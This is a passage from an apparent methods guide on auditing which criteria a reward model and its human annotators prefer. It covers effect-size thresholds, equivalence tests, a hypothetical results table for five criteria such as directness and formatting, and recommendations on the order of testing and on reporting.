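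For each criterion, an LLM rewrites 800 responses twice, as in RATE, to produce two versions that differ in that criterion. The reward model scores both versions. A different person judges each pair and has to choose one version. For factual accuracy, only 80 of the 800 edits are usable, because most responses contain no claim that the LLM can make false without changing something else.

### Setting thresholds

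Before looking at any results, researchers decide how large an effect has to be to matter. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, call this the smallest effect size of interest, and suggest asking what result would change what someone does. No single value suits every study, so researchers need to state and justify their choice.

In this audit, the researchers would act on a preference if judges chose one version at least 55% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.2 points in the reward model's scores under the Bradley-Terry formula. For held-out pairs they set a lower threshold of 3 percentage points above or below 50%, because responses in ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once and each property has less influence. In the test of stated reasons, they require a match rate of 10%, about twice the rate of accidental matches in a pilot.

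Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, also recommends setting such bounds in advance. Otherwise, researchers can choose them to suit the result. If judges chose the formatted version 51% of the time, with an interval of 48% to 54%, bounds of 45% and 55% would let a researcher dismiss formatting, while bounds of 49% and 51% would leave the question open.

The bounds also determine how much data each test needs. Movva and colleagues leave out features with a prevalence below 5% when they compare preferences across datasets. In this audit, 5% of the held-out data would be 200 pairs, with a margin of error of almost 6 points. A margin of 3 points requires about 750 pairs, or a prevalence of 19%.

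The ranges in the table are 90% intervals. If an interval lies entirely within the bounds, the researchers can treat the effect as negligible. As Tomek and colleagues explain, this is the same as passing two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each bound. If the interval lies entirely outside the bounds, the effect is large enough to matter. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* uses both rules. An interval that crosses a bound leaves the question unresolved.

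| Criterion | Prevalence | Held-out gain (points above 50%) | Share of stated reasons | Effect on reward model's score | Judges choosing the version with more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 30% | +11 (9 to 13) | 22% (20 to 24) | +0.60 (0.54 to 0.66) | 62% (59 to 65) |
| Longer | 80% | +7 (6 to 8) | 4% (3 to 5) | +0.02 (−0.04 to 0.08) | 49% (46 to 52) |
| Structured formatting | 40% | +8 (6 to 10) | 8% (7 to 9) | +0.70 (0.64 to 0.76) | 51% (48 to 54) |
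| Factual accuracy | 1% | +5 (−8 to 18) | 31% (29 to 33) | +0.15 (−0.03 to 0.33) | 56% (47 to 65) |
| Polite | 35% | 0 (−2 to 2) | 15% (13 to 17) | +0.08 (0.02 to 0.14) | 51% (48 to 54) |
| *Bounds set in advance* | – | −3 and +3 | 10% | −0.2 and +0.2 | 45% and 55% |

The held-out gain includes only pairs whose responses differ on the criterion. The researchers also put an irrelevant edit, a reworded sentence, through the same steps. It changed the score by 0.01 points on average, and judges chose the reworded version 50% of the time.

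### What each combination of results means

"Direct answer" passes every test. The simplest explanation is that annotators wanted direct answers and the reward model learned this from their labels. But the averages could hide prompts where directness is a fault. If 20% of the prompts were ambiguous, and judges chose the direct version 45% of the time on those and 66% of the time on the rest, the overall figure would still be 62%. Movva and colleagues describe a similar risk in HH-RLHF, whose annotators tended to reject responses that expressed uncertainty or asked clarifying questions. A reward model could learn from those labels to avoid uncertainty even when it is appropriate. The researchers should therefore sort the prompts by whether a good answer needs a caveat or a question, and repeat the edits on each group.

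"Longer" predicts the labels, but making a response longer affects neither the reward model's scores nor the judges' judgements. Length must therefore accompany something else that annotators wanted, probably completeness. Penalising length would do little to this reward model, because it doesn't reward length. A chatbot trained with it could still write longer answers, because it would be rewarded for whatever usually makes answers longer.

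This verdict could be wrong if the edits added only padding. The same doubt applies to Reber and colleagues' small estimates for length. The researchers should next repeat the test with longer versions that explain each step more fully.

"Structured formatting" predicts the labels and raises the reward model's score, but it doesn't matter to the judges. The model seems to have learned to reward formatting as a stand-in for something that usually came with it, such as a well-organised explanation. Of the five results, only this one suggests a fault in the model.

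The weak point is that the judges are not the original annotators, who may really have liked headings and lists. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people's preference for structure was about as strong as that of reward models, which gives some reason to think the annotators did like them. The best next step is to show the edited pairs to some of the original annotators.

Comparing a model's preferences with people's is worth doing before trying to correct the model. Bharadwaj and colleagues fine-tuned reward models on new pairs in which the rejected response had one of the five properties they studied. Disagreement with human judges fell by 17.1 percentage points for jargon, which people disliked. For structure, it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the training reduced a preference that had already matched people's.

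"Factual accuracy" is the most common stated reason, but the responses differ on it in only 1% of pairs. Both can be true, because an annotator can praise the preferred response for its accuracy even if the other was just as accurate. With 40 usable held-out pairs, the data can't show whether accuracy affects choices. Reducing the margin of error to 3 points would take about 75,000 held-out pairs of the same kind.

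The 1% prevalence figure may be wrong, however, because readers who don't look anything up can miss an error that an annotator spotted and agree that the two responses are equally accurate. The researchers should have specialists check 300 pairs. If accuracy differed in 15% of them, the held-out data would contain about 600 pairs that differ in accuracy, and specialists could mark enough of those to run the test. If the specialists confirmed the 1% figure, the researchers would need to create pairs in which one response contains an error and have annotators label them.

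Annotators often give "polite" as a reason for their choices, and the responses often differ in politeness, but politeness doesn't predict the labels or affect the judges. It probably does affect the reward model, since the interval excludes zero, but the effect is too small to matter, because an advantage of 0.08 points corresponds to a 52% chance of winning. Annotators seem to mention politeness because they think good answers are polite, not because it decides their choices.

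Opposite preferences could produce the same result. Suppose 15% of annotators choose the more polite response 65% of the time, and the rest choose it 47% of the time. The average is still about 50%. To check for this, researchers can estimate a separate weight for each annotator, as Movva and colleagues did for Community Alignment. The standard deviation of these weights was 0.42 for using paragraphs instead of lists, and at most 0.22 for every other feature. If the weights for politeness averaged zero but had a standard deviation of 0.42 on this audit's scale, about a third of annotators would choose either the more polite or the less polite response at least 60% of the time.

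### Failed tests with wide intervals

None of the estimated effects for factual accuracy is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant to annotators, judges or the model. The judges' interval runs from 47% to 65%, which includes both no preference and a preference stronger than the one for direct answers. With 80 judgements, a true preference of 62% would fail to reach significance a little under half the time. The interval for politeness, by contrast, is 48% to 54%, which rules out any preference the researchers had said they would act on. A table that gave only p-values would show both results as "not significant".

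Even a narrow interval can miss the true value. The table has 20 intervals, and on average two of them will. A small error wouldn't change most of the verdicts, but it could change the one on formatting, because the upper limit there is 54%, only one percentage point below the bound. That is another reason to repeat the test before retraining the model.

### Why the results shouldn't be averaged

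Leaving prevalence aside, "direct answer" passes four tests, "structured formatting" passes two, and the other three criteria pass one each. A score based on these counts would make "longer", "factual accuracy" and "polite" look equally well supported, even though each needs a different next step. The researchers should look for what length is a proxy for, collect new data on accuracy, and probably stop worrying about politeness. The score would also make formatting look half supported and hide the disagreement between the model and the judges, which is why formatting is important.

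Giving the tests different weights wouldn't help, because a large effect on the reward model can't make up for the lack of an effect on people if the claim is about people. It would also be hard to decide how to count an unresolved test. Counting it as a failure would penalise a criterion such as accuracy for having too little data, and leaving it out would let a criterion score well because researchers had barely tested it.

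A published average can also hide disagreement between its component ratings. *RewardExplainer* averages three ratings, each out of 2, to measure the quality of a set of criteria. On the reward model FsfairX, the method Contrastive Explanations scored 0.75 overall. Its criteria scored 1.06 for being neither too broad nor too narrow, but only 0.49 for describing the direction of the difference correctly. Someone trying to improve the method would need the separate ratings.

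### The order that saves most effort

Researchers should first check that readers apply a criterion's wording consistently and then measure its prevalence, because a problem with either could make the later tests meaningless. Neither step needs labels. Researchers can skip the held-out test for a criterion with very low prevalence, since the result would be unresolved.

Held-out prediction comes next because it uses existing labels. Stated reasons follow if the dataset has them. Criteria that fail at this stage should still be tested on the reward model, because it could have learned the preference from other data and because, at the price Reber and colleagues paid, rewriting 800 responses twice costs only about $2.

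Human judgements cost far more. Bharadwaj and colleagues paid participants $1 per judgement, so judging all the edits in this audit would cost $3,280. A developer interested only in the reward model's faults could begin by spending $1,600 on judgements for "direct answer" and "structured formatting", the two criteria that clearly affect its scores. These two have similar results on the labels and the model, so it takes human judgements to tell them apart. Someone making claims about what people want would need judgements on the other criteria as well.

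Retraining comes last. In this audit, only formatting could justify it, and only if the original annotators don't care about formatting either.

### What to report

Other researchers can't check a verdict without knowing how the audit reached it. At a minimum, the report should state:

- How the researchers split the data, and whether the parts share prompts or annotators. Here the split was 10,000, 6,000 and 4,000 pairs.
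- How many candidates they tried (60 here) and how they chose among them, since some useless ones pass by chance.
- The baselines. The five criteria together might predict 58% of the held-out labels, compared with 56% for word count alone and 68% for the reward model. The 58% means little without the other two figures. The results of the irrelevant edit belong here too.
- The exact models that marked, rewrote and judged the responses, with their instructions, and who the human judges were.
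- How many edits failed and why. The 80 usable edits for accuracy come from responses with claims that are easy to falsify, so they don't represent all 800.
- The thresholds, when the researchers set them, and an interval for every result. If several results come from the same pair, the interval has to allow for that. *RewardExplainer* does so by resampling whole pairs. In one training run, its criteria passed both edits 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o's, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 9.4.
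- Which claim they are making about each criterion: that it summarises the labels, that it drives this reward model's scores, or that it influenced the annotators.

For "direct answer", the researchers could make the first two claims with confidence and call the third likely. For "structured formatting", they could make only the first two, and for "longer", only the first. They could say that annotators often cite politeness but that its average effect is too small to matter. They should report that annotators often mention "factual accuracy" but that the audit couldn't test whether it affects their choices.
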